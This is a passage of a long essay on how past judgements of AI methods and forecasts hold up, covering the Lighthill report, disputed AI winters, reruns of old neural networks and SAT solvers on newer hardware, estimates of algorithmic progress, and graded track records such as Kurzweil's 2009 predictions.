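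Lighthill judged automation fairly because he compared it with ordinary engineering on similar jobs. He was less fair to the bridge category, which he valued mainly for what it contributed to the other two. Most branches of pure mathematics would also fail if engineers judged them mainly by their usefulness to other fields.

Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, graded Lighthill's survey judgement by judgement. Martin Lam, a former civil servant who admitted that he was no authority on the whole field, concluded that Lighthill had got "probably more things right than wrong". Lighthill's 25-year period ended in 1997, and a few of Lam's grades look different when judged from that date.

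| Lighthill's judgement in 1972 | Lam's grade in 1990 | Position in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are making good progress at reading print | Right | Right |
| Reading handwriting is "completely out of reach" | Mostly right | Wrong: neural networks were reading cheques |
| Spending on the recognition of ordinary speech was wasted | Still valid | Doubtful: dictation software was on sale |
| Prospects for commercially useful translation are poor | Too gloomy | Too gloomy |
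| Specialised programs do better than general ones | Right | Right |

Lighthill's pessimism about handwriting and speech recognition proved wrong for the same reason. He thought a machine could learn to recognise words from examples only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. The systems that proved him wrong learned from very large numbers of examples. He was judging what programmers could achieve by putting in knowledge by hand, and about that he was largely right.

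His larger forecast also did well. No machine in 2000 could learn and reason across a wide range of subjects, and the able scientists who had written to him in 1972 about an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s were badly wrong. He was right to answer them by comparing earlier predictions with results. He was also sensible about SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's MIT program that discussed a table of toy blocks in English. Lighthill admired it greatly but doubted that its methods would extend to a wider world. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM, reports that Winograd later said he had carefully scripted the program's famous conversation and that it had never worked reliably.

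None of this shows that the Council was right to withhold money from basic research. Even if Lighthill was right about AI in 1972, a small, steady grant could still have been worth paying, for the same reason that ARPA could have kept a few people working on neural networks.

### Whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s

Popular histories describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first AI winter and blame Lighthill for starting it. There is some truth in this for Britain. Howe writes that the academic establishment lost confidence in AI for a decade. His department had only four academic staff before the government's Alvey programme began in 1983, and grew to 15 under it.

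Lam, who had sat on a government research committee, gives a believable explanation of how one report could have so much influence. When his colleagues faced a difficult question, they waited for somebody to express a strong opinion and then supported it, much like a jury he was serving on at the time. He thought Lighthill's report mainly influenced people who had never read it and knew only that it was against AI.

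Even at Edinburgh, the damage was smaller than the low number of staff suggests. Two leading researchers had only moved to the computer science department in 1979. During the lean years, David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that strongly influenced Japan's large AI programme of the 1980s.

Haigh denies that there was a winter for AI as a whole. His main evidence is the membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. It grew by about 19% a year before Lighthill's report and 23% a year after it. The whole association grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was also becoming more popular compared with the rest of computing. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during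 the supposed winter. Its growth had paused in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age.

These figures are good evidence that interest in AI grew, but much weaker evidence about money, because a student who paid a small subscription counted as much as the head of a laboratory. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and three laboratories employing 100 of them receive 80% of its money. If those three lose half their funding and nobody else's changes, the field loses 40% of its money. Its membership could still grow by half in the same year if 500 people took up the subject elsewhere.

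Something like this may have happened in the United States. ARPA had given MIT and Stanford large sums with few conditions, and in 1973 Congress forbade it to pay for work without a direct military purpose. Haigh accepts that any cuts hurt these famous laboratories most, but adds that their members were also the most likely to write memoirs, so the field may have remembered their troubles as everyone's. He gives no budgets, and without them we can't tell how large any cuts were.

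Lighthill's report probably had little to do with the American cuts. The Congressional rule came from worries, which had grown during the Vietnam War, about military influence over universities. According to the history site Technology's Stories, ARPA had begun to reduce its AI spending at the start of the 1970s because researchers had not kept their promises. If that is right, the cuts began before Lighthill wrote his report, so it can't have been the original cause, though it may have encouraged American officials who were already sceptical.

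### The collapse of the late 1980s

There is much better evidence for the later winter. In the early 1980s companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists. The most famous, R1 (also known as XCON), configured computer orders. In 1983 the American defence agency, by then called DARPA, began a large programme that included a self-driving vehicle, which it abandoned at the end of 1987. Most of the new market for expert systems collapsed soon afterwards, and by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

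Haigh blames the collapse of the expert systems market largely on the cost of upkeep. Buyers who had wanted to replace expensive experts had to hire new ones to maintain the systems. DEC's XCON started with 480 rules, and by 1989 the company employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few other companies could afford to do the same.

This makes Lighthill's advice look worse than his forecast. He had recommended practical, narrow programs that contained a great deal of human knowledge, which is exactly what expert systems were. In 1990, Lam still counted their commercial success in his favour. Lighthill had seen that general programs failed without such knowledge, but he had not asked how much work it would take to write it all down and keep it up to date.

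At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case that he said some people called an "AI winter". Within five years, the defence programme would collapse, start-up companies would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Much of this happened roughly on time. But McDermott had called the full scenario unlikely, so he deserves credit for a good warning and not for a forecast.

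The renaming makes this winter hard to measure too. Researchers on neural networks often called their field machine learning or pattern recognition, partly because textbooks had come to treat AI as symbolic AI. A popular 1983 textbook gave only two sentences to attempts to start from a random network, and dismissed them on the ground that none had succeeded. A count of the words "artificial intelligence" therefore falls in the years when backpropagation was spreading. The winter also did not affect every country. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

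### Citations as a measure of fashion

Citations avoid part of this problem, because a paper can cite Rosenblatt or Minsky whatever its author calls the field. In *Neurons spike back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières told the history of AI as a contest between neural networks and symbolic AI, and compared how often scientific papers cited each. Neural networks had the larger share of citations in the early years, symbolic AI led from about the mid-1960s until the 1990s, and neural networks dominated in the 2010s. Symbolic AI took the lead before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, which agrees with what Olazaran learned from his interviews.

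A method's share of papers can fall, however, while research on it grows. Suppose researchers publish 900 symbolic papers and 100 on neural networks in one year, and 1,800 and 7,200 some years later. The symbolic share drops from 90% to 20%, even though the number of symbolic papers doubles. A falling share shows that a method has become less popular relative to others, but not that researchers have abandoned it or that it has stopped making progress. Citations also don't show whether people follow a method because it works or because everyone else does.

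In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos used the text of research papers to measure how widely AI research was spread across topics. They found that this variety had stopped growing in recent years. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than papers from universities and had more influence. Company researchers concentrated on neural networks that need a lot of data and computing power.

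Since then, companies have become even more dominant in building AI systems. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* credits them with nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% the year before. Universities still produced more of the most highly cited papers. Companies therefore have most of the control over which large systems are built, but less over which ideas researchers discuss.

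### Whether money now favours neural networks

Money can bias research. In medicine, a 2017 review by the Cochrane network found that studies paid for by a product's manufacturer were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. Many people who now assess neural networks work for companies that sell them or hope to. They have at least as large a stake in how neural networks are judged as Minsky and Papert had in 1969, so a reader who counts that stake against *Perceptrons* should also count it against current assessments.

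A financial stake in neural networks matters less when the claim is about what they can already do, because others can check it. Anyone who speaks both languages can check a translation, and a computer can check a proof. Money also can't explain how neural networks first overtook rival methods in computer vision, since most of it arrived afterward. In 2012 a team of three at the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on two graphics cards made for video games.

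Bias is more likely in judgements that nobody can check yet, such as how far larger networks will go. Even on that question, researchers disagree despite the money in the field. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report published in March 2025, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would lead to general intelligence. Some of them had an interest in that answer, since researchers whose own methods lack funding have reasons to doubt the popular one.

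Comparisons with neglected methods are the hardest to trust because a method with little money tends to make little progress, which is the weakness in Laudan's rule. Companies have spent billions on neural networks, while nobody has spent anything similar on the alternatives. Neural networks might well win with equal resources too, but their present lead doesn't prove that they would.

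## Rerunning old neural networks with later hardware and data

Researchers can partly separate a method's merits from its resources by rerunning an old program and changing only the computer, the data or the training method each time. If an old network does well when only the computer is new, the failures its critics saw were mostly due to the computer's limits. If it does well only with a better training method, the critics had found a real weakness, though perhaps a fixable one.

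### A digit reader from 1989

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained a multilayer network to read digits from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. They trained it on 7,291 digits and tested it on another 2,007.

The network was convolutional, meaning that groups of units shared their weights. Each first-layer unit took its input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The 64 units in a group applied the same weights to different patches, so together they detected one feature, such as an edge, anywhere in the image. Because of this sharing, 9,760 adjustable numbers controlled 64,660 connections. After three days of training on a Sun workstation, the network misread 102 of the test digits, or 5.0%. A network of similar size without shared weights misread 8.1%.

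LeCun and colleagues remarked that their digit-reading network scaled up far better than anyone would have expected from results on small artificial problems. A year earlier, Minsky and Papert had complained that the case for the new networks rested on such problems. One network wasn't enough to settle the dispute, but it was the type of evidence Minsky and Papert had asked for.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt this network for a blog post, *Deep Neural Nets* (2022). He believed the original images were lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a later public collection, and he guessed a few details that the 1989 paper left out. His copy made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits, which is the fair baseline for his other results. His laptop finished the training in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the Sun workstation. The extra speed did not by itself improve accuracy, because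 the same network trained in the same way makes about the same mistakes on any computer.

He then added modern training methods one after another, and separately tried more data.

| Version of the network | Errors on 2,007 digits |
|---|---|
| Methods and amount of data from 1989 | 82 |
| New formula for measuring the error in training | 87 |
| Also a new rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Also training images shifted by up to a pixel, and more passes | 43 |
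| Also simpler units, some switched off at random in training, and more passes | 32 |
| Methods from 1989, about seven times the data, and more passes | 54 |
| Modern methods and about seven times the data | 24 |

Better methods removed about 60% of the errors, and more data alone removed about a third. None of the methods needed a newer computer. Karpathy estimated that they would have lengthened the 1989 training from three days to almost twelve, which was still feasible. This is evidence that early networks were limited by more than computing power.

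The contributions of data, hardware and ideas are harder to separate than the table makes them look. Extra data also needs extra calculation. A hundred passes through 50,000 images is 5 million presentations, about 30 times as many as in 1989, so the Sun would have needed about three months. Fast machines also help people find better methods. Trying 100 variations takes two and a half hours at 90 seconds each, but ten months at three days each. In a rerun, gains from the resulting methods count entirely as gains from ideas, even if nobody would have found those methods on slow machines.

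Karpathy soon ran out of easy improvements and concluded that improving the results much more would take a larger network, and so more computing power. He also tried a miniature transformer with about as many weights as the 1989 network, and it did worse than the old design. Someone who had compared the two only at this size would have wrongly predicted that the old design had the better future.

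### Plain networks on graphics cards

*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) came closer to testing the effect of hardware alone. Many researchers then thought that plain networks with many layers were impractical to train, because the error signal fades as it passes back through the layers. Successful deep networks shared weights or trained each layer in a separate stage. Cireşan and his colleagues asked whether plain networks only needed more training than anyone had been able to give them.

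"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) used ordinary backpropagation, which it called "ancient", on a graphics card that ran the training about 40 times faster than a normal processor. The best network had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights, and misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits (0.35%). Training it took 114.5 hours, and would have taken about six months without the graphics card. The smallest of the five networks, with 1.34 million weights, misread 49 digits.

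Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that a fast machine allowed an old method to narrowly beat more complicated ones. Those methods had set the previous records, with error rates of 0.39% and 0.40%, and the old method misread four or five fewer digits in 10,000.

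They also changed the training data. Before every pass they stretched, rotated and warped the 60,000 training images, so the network hardly ever saw the same image twice. Doing this well required some knowledge of handwriting. For example, they rotated 1s and 7s less than the other digits because the two look alike. This technique dated from 2003, and they reported no results without it, so we can't tell how well the network would have done with the graphics card alone.

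The next year the same group used graphics cards to train convolutional networks. *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Ciresan, Meier and colleagues, reported the best published results on two sets of object images, and again an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST. The method was therefore already giving the best results on small images before the contest that made it famous.

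That contest used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network with 60 million weights, which they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in about six days. Each entry was allowed five guesses at the label of each test photograph. All five of the network's guesses were wrong for about 15% of the photographs, compared with about 26% for the best rival entry. According to The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, vision researchers had been fairly sceptical of such networks until then.

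The winning network was designed much like the 1989 digit reader, but it had far more data, a far faster machine and several newer training methods, including randomly switching off units, as Karpathy did. We can't tell from its result how much each of these contributed, but a later experiment gives part of the answer. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt a series of image networks and measured the compute, or amount of calculation, that each needed to match the 2012 result. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44. With the methods of 2019, the two graphics cards of 2012 could in principle have done the job in three or four hours, so even the best-known success of raw computing power also depended on the methods available.

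### Old logic solvers on new computers

If we judge neural networks using later machines, we should judge symbolic AI the same way. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is a good test case. A SAT solver takes a long list of logical conditions on statements that can each be true or false, and has to find values that meet every condition or establish that none exist. SAT solvers manipulate explicit symbols and don't learn from training examples, so they are closely related to the theorem provers of the 1950s.

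*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared two teams of three solvers. One team had solvers from 1996 to 2003 and ran on a 2019 computer, while the other had solvers from 2016 to 2019 and ran on a 1999 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table counts the problems that at least one of a team's three solvers finished.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
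|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

Twenty years of better hardware alone added 37 solved problems, as did twenty years of better algorithms alone. Together they added 111, so a third of the total gain appeared only when both changed and can't fairly be assigned to either. The true interaction may be larger, because the maximum score was 200.

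The tie also depends on how one counts. On average, each new solver finished 94 problems on the old machine and each old solver finished 80 on the new one, so by this count algorithms contributed slightly more than hardware. The benefit of newer hardware varied widely between solvers. The new computer raised the score of siege, a 2003 solver, from 37 to 93, but raised that of Grasp, from 1996, only from 73 to 76. Fichte and colleagues also had to use programs and computers that still worked, and one solver's developers had lost its source code. The team chose problems from competitions held in 2009 and 2012. Other researchers had often used these problems to tune their solvers, which probably gave the newer programs some advantage.

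Their most useful result for judging old methods concerns a solver written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. It uses the basic search technique of the early 1960s, which tries values one at a time and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It solved 6 problems on the 1999 machine and 4 on the 2019 machine. Knuth's version of a technique from the 1990s, which also records the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating it, solved 31 on the older machine and 98 on the newer one. Lighthill's warning about the combinatorial explosion fits the early technique well, since it solved no more problems after two decades of faster computers, but it does not fit the later technique.

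SAT is a favourable case for symbolic AI because the whole problem is already stated in logic. Faster hardware would do less for programs that depended on hand-written knowledge of the world. On a modern computer, SHRDLU would presumably answer questions about the same toy blocks, but faster. A program that learns can turn extra compute and data into abilities that nobody wrote in, and one that searches can at least look further, while a set of rules only runs faster. This difference was a better reason to bet on neural networks than their resemblance to the brain, but it was hard to see before anyone could train several layers.

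### Compute and algorithms in language models

There are too many past language models, which are networks that learn to predict text, to rerun them all. Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, instead collected published results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula relating each model's accuracy to its size, training data and date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

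At that rate, the improvement in algorithms from 2014 to 2023 would be worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. The compute that developers actually used grew about a million-fold over the same years. Averaged over the possible orders of adding the improvements, larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the gain in accuracy, and better algorithms for 5–40%.

These estimates come from historical data, not experiments. The newest models were usually also the largest, so the effects of better methods and greater scale are hard to separate statistically. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed out that no pair of models in their data showed a gain from algorithms close to 22,000-fold.

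In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by replacing the improvements in a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time. Most improvements gave a gain of less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move to transformers from an earlier design called the LSTM, gave a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate effects would have given 21.7, so the effects partly overlapped. Even after adding generous estimates from other studies for changes they had not tested, they got a factor of only about 76 for small models.

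Gundlach and colleagues found most of the remaining gain by varying the size of the models. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a running memory of it, while a transformer can look back at all the earlier words at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The researchers extended the two trends to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated the transformer's advantage there at 352 times. They attributed a further factor of 3.7 to a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, and estimated the total gain from algorithms at 3,360 times. That is nearly twelve doublings, more than ten of which come from the transformer and the better rule.

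The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, so the figure of 352 depends on the trends continuing far beyond anything tested. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. With equal effort, the gap might have been smaller.

More recent work attributes more of the progress to data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The early collection held only about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later ones drew on the whole web and used trained filters to pick out useful text. Better text mattered more than better designs in these experiments, though Patel and Han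 called it naive to conclude that the work on models was unimportant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now accepts that much of what people called algorithmic progress may have come from better data and a handful of changes that help mainly at large scale.

### Why the split depends on scale

No single number can describe the share of progress due to algorithms. Suppose, for example, that two methods both have a 16% error rate with one unit of compute. The old method needs 16 times as much compute each time it halves its error rate, and the new one needs 8 times as much.

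| Error rate | Compute for the old method | Compute for the new method | Advantage of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1 | 1 | none |
| 8% | 16 | 8 | 2 times |
| 4% | 256 | 64 | 4 times |
| 2% | 4,096 | 512 | 8 times |

The same invention looks worthless on a small machine but saves seven-eighths of the computation on a large one. The improvement requires both the invention and the larger hardware, so an observer who credits either one is partly right. If the new method also had a fixed overhead, it would perform worse than the old one at small sizes, as the miniature transformer did against the 1989 digit reader.

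The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline model. In an extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, a steadily growing series of modern models gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to the LSTM, but stays exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Someone could therefore report either rapid progress or none for the same models.

The critics could only run small experiments, so even a fair comparison of two methods in 1965 might have found no difference between them, or favoured the one that would later lose. Minsky and Papert understood that behaviour at small sizes is a poor guide to behaviour at large ones. But they used this only to warn that early successes would fade, when a method that fails at small sizes can also succeed at large ones.

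### What a forecaster could have expected in 1969

Transistor counts give a rough idea of how much more powerful computers became between *Perceptrons* and the ImageNet contest. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the 43 years from 1969 to 2012 contain 21.5 doublings, and

2²¹·⁵ ≈ 3,000,000

A doubling every two years understates the growth in compute available to train a network, because chips also ran faster and researchers learned to use many processors at once. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in each recent decade, compared with 32 for a doubling every two years. Even a factor of 100 per decade, sustained for 43 years, would multiply computing power per euro by about 400 million. At either rate, the critics of 1969 had seen neural networks run on machines millions of times less powerful than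 later ones.

They had some warning of this. In 1965 Gordon Moore of Fairchild Semiconductor predicted in a trade magazine that the number of components on a chip would double every year until 1975. Anyone who believed him in 1969 would have expected a 64-fold increase over the next six years. But Moore had only a handful of data points, and he didn't forecast beyond ten years. In 1975 he slowed his rate to a doubling every two years. Someone who had extended the original rate from 1969 to 2012 would have expected growth of about 9 trillion times, which is three million times too high. A sensible forecaster could have known that computers would improve enormously, but not by how much or for how long.

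Shannon's 1963 forecast holds up well against this arithmetic. He compared about ten billion neurons in the brain with a few thousand simulated ones. If a few thousand means 3,000, closing the gap takes between 21 and 22 doublings. At Moore's original rate, that would have taken until about 1985, just after the end of Shannon's "decade or two", and at the slower rate until 2006. Moore's article appeared after Shannon's forecast, but it would have given him no reason to change it.

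It is less clear that the neural networks of the 1960s failed for lack of compute, because a computer of that decade could have trained the 1989 digit reader in about 18 hours. The training took 167,693 presentations with 64,660 connections. At about six arithmetic operations per connection per presentation, that is about 65 billion operations. The 18-hour estimate assumes a million operations a second, and the CDC 6600, the fastest computer of the mid-1960s, could do at least that. Time on such a machine was expensive and few people had any, but the calculation was possible before *Perceptrons* appeared.

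Cireşan and colleagues counted more than 10¹⁵ weight updates in training each of their 2010 networks. A machine that did a million updates a second would need over 30 years to train one, so these networks were out of reach on hardware that slow.

So in 1969 nobody could have won an image contest with a large network, however good their ideas. But somebody with the right training method, several thousand digitised digits and ample computer time could perhaps have read zip codes twenty years early. Widrow and the SRI group lacked the method above all, as they said themselves. Larger machines might have helped them find it sooner, but they would still have needed it.

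A forecaster also could not easily have predicted what the extra compute would achieve. Fei-Fei Li began the ImageNet collection in 2006, so she had more reason than most to expect progress. Yet VentureBeat's *10 years on, AI pioneers Hinton, LeCun, Li say deep learning revolution* quotes her describing what happened after 2012 as a revolution she "could not have dreamed of".

### The hardware lottery

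The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Training one consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which ordinary processors do slowly because they are built to carry out varied instructions one after another. Graphics cards were built to draw video games, which requires doing many simple multiplications at once. Hooker notes that a 2012 project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and that a year later another project did the same job with two cores and four graphics cards.

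If Hooker is right, many judgments of old methods actually reflect the hardware of the time. The argument also applies to today's successful methods. Companies now design chips specifically for neural networks, so an idea that needs a different type of calculation is at a disadvantage, and its poor results may be only weak evidence against it.

"Lottery" seems too strong a word for what happened in the 1960s, though. Rosenblatt and the SRI group built their own hardware for neural networks. Minos had 6,600 adjustable weights, more than half the number of free parameters in the 1989 digit reader, but it still could not train a second layer. Symbolic AI also had its own hardware in the 1980s, when companies sold computers designed to run Lisp, but ordinary workstations soon overtook them. Hardware that suits a method clearly helps, but these cases suggest that it is not enough.

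Supporters of any failed idea can defend it by saying that the right machine hasn't been built yet. The claim deserves attention when they can also say what calculation the method needs, why present machines do it badly, and how results improve as machines get better at it. Supporters of neural networks could do very little of this in 1969, but could do all of it by 2010.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), made a broader claim in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but that progress then levels off. In the long run, he wrote, general methods that use growing compute overtake these programs. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

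Sutton argued for two general methods, search and learning, though his argument is often read as a vindication of neural networks. The program that beat Kasparov at chess relied on search. By Sutton's standard, the optimists of 1957 had found one of the right methods for chess, and symbolic AI's mistake was to trust hand-written knowledge so much. Lighthill's advice to build narrow programs full of human knowledge was nearly the opposite of Sutton's.

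The reruns support Sutton only in part. In 2010, plain networks with no built-in knowledge of images did match more specialised designs once they had enough compute. But the shared weights of the 1989 network encoded the human knowledge that a feature can appear anywhere in an image, and they cut errors by more than a third. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised this objection soon after Sutton's essay appeared. He pointed out that people also design the networks and prepare the training data, so the methods still depend on human ingenuity, applied in a different place.

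Sutton's examples are also all successes, chosen after the outcome was known. Knuth's solver with the search technique of the early 1960s was general, but twenty years of hardware improvements did not help it. The perceptron was general too, and extra compute does not remove the limits that Minsky and Papert proved for it. A forecaster who knew the bitter lesson in 1969 would still not have known which general method to choose. The lesson can hardly be refuted, because "in the long run" sets no deadline. Pierce found the same fault in Minsky's bet on handwriting.

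Some of the people who benefited most from scaling now express reservations about it. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 network, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research to follow.

### When lack of compute excuses a critic

Defenders of the critics of neural networks often say that the method failed for lack of compute, and that nobody could have foreseen such powerful machines. This is a good excuse for someone who limited the claim to the machines of the day or to a stated period. Shannon limited his claim in both ways. A funder who turned down a large perceptron in 1965 because the electronics were inadequate has the same excuse. The 2010 rerun supports it, since the largest plain networks needed machines that nobody had then.

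Slow hardware is a much weaker excuse for a claim that wasn't limited to the computers of its time. In 1969 Minsky and Papert guessed that multilayer networks would be sterile, and they didn't add "until computers improve". In 1988 Papert maintained that the famous new demonstrations could have run on the computers of 1970. The estimate for the digit reader suggests that he was right, which makes his position harder to defend. If the machines of 1970 were good enough for useful multilayer networks, the 1969 guess was wrong about the method and not only about the hardware. He and Minsky can still fairly say that no one then knew how to train such a network, but that would have justified "nobody knows how" much better than "sterile".

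It also matters whether the critic considered how much future machines might help a rival method. In his 1968 reply to Dreyfus, Papert did so for symbolic programs but not for self-organising networks. The question was worth asking about symbolic programs, since Knuth's version of the 1990s search technique solved about three times as many problems on the newer computer. Papert could not have answered it for the networks, because there was no training method to extrapolate from, but he could have said that he didn't know.

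Finally, a critic may claim that a larger machine would not help because the difficulty grows faster than the machine. Lack of compute is no excuse here, since the claim is about what more compute would do. It needs a separate test on larger machines. In tests so far, the claim was right about the earliest SAT technique and about perceptrons computing parity, but wrong about multilayer networks recognizing digits, which improved as they grew.

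## Graded track records, surveys and forecasting tournaments

Judging how well a person or group predicts requires many of their forecasts, including the dull ones that nobody quotes. Rerunning an old program can help assess a method, but not the people who predicted how it would do. Some researchers collect past forecasts from old books and articles, while others ask people to write down new ones and wait to see what happens.

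### A database of 257 predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, searched the internet for predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues report that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. The standard deviation of the predicted dates, excluding those after 2100, was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and those that had already failed followed the same pattern.

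Similar spreads don't prove that the two groups were equally accurate, because one group's dates could still be centred closer to the truth. But a wide spread does set a minimum for a group's error. If human-level AI arrives in year T, and the predicted years have average m and standard deviation s, then

average squared error = s² + (m − T)²

and the square root of this can't be less than s, whatever T turns out to be. Measured this way, the experts' typical error will be at least 26 years.

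Some of that spread exists only because the predictions span six decades. Someone who said "in twenty years" every year from 1950 to 2012 would have predicted dates from 1970 to 2032, with a standard deviation of about 18 years. The 26-year figure therefore probably overstates how much experts disagreed at any one time.

Muehlhauser found a more serious problem when he sorted 65 forecasts by individuals from a version of this collection. About 70% came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The futurists swapped ideas on the same mailing lists, so their 18 forecasts are not independent. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, so MIRI's searchers could find them easily. Muehlhauser suspects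 that people with friends in machine learning would have found a different set of forecasts.

The collection also contains only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all extrapolated from trends in computing power. These don't show what researchers in general expected while expert systems rose and fell. Muehlhauser adds that most early AI publications gave no dates, and that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write any down. If so, the collection makes the early field look more optimistic than it was.

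### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is easier to grade because it made many predictions for a single year, 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. The volunteers worked through the statements in random order and could count one as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 assessments, 42% were favourable (27% "true" and 15% "weakly true"), 14% were "weakly false" and 32% were "false". They could not classify the other 11%.

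Kurzweil's own figures were much higher. Reviews he commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108, or in another version 127 out of 147 (86%). In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the software engineer Dan Luu says he regraded the predictions behind the 86% figure and found only 7% accurate, which would be about ten of the 147.

Such a large gap must come partly from different standards. A grader has to decide how to divide a sentence that makes several claims, how much credit a near miss deserves, and what to do with a prediction that was already half true when the author wrote it. Armstrong and colleagues gave their volunteers a sensible rule for some of these cases. A prediction had to be useful to someone planning in 1999, not just impressive to a reader in 2009.

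Only one volunteer assessed all 172 statements. Because the statements were in random order, the others still judged a fair sample of the whole book rather than just its opening chapters. The volunteer who finished made almost a third of all the assessments. To check whether this person had swayed the result, Armstrong and colleagues gave each volunteer equal weight, and the percentages moved by only about one point.

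Using several graders dilutes individual mistakes and also reveals which predictions are hard to judge. Suppose that three graders each reach the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is then right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

so errors fall by half. If all three dislike Kurzweil, however, their shared bias survives the vote.

Blinding is meant to counter shared bias by hiding whatever might sway the graders, such as the forecaster's name or other graders' verdicts. A separate group of volunteers, recruited through another website, judged 57% of Kurzweil's predictions false or weakly false, compared with 46% in the main study. Armstrong and colleagues trust the separate group's result less because its grading was neither blinded nor randomised. An organiser could also hide the names of rival AI methods, although a grader who knew the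 history would often guess which method was which.

Even with perfect grading, we can't judge Kurzweil's skill from his score of 42% alone. The score would be poor for predictions that anyone could have made in 1999 and excellent for surprising ones. Armstrong and colleagues found it impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific, but they admitted that surprise is very difficult to judge in hindsight. To measure surprise properly, somebody would have had to ask other informed people in 1999 how likely they thought each prediction was.

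### Forecasters who grade themselves

Kurzweil's example is a good reason to distrust people who grade their own predictions, but they can make their grading easy to check. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, its editors publicly grade them, giving a reason for each verdict and keeping the original wording. They counted 33 of the 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

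That is a score of 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial successes earn half a point, and 67% if they earn a full point. The choice matters even more for the ten forecasts from 2025, which included two hits, five partial successes and three misses. Their scores under the same three methods are 20%, 45% and 70%. The editors advise readers to be suspicious of the partial verdicts.

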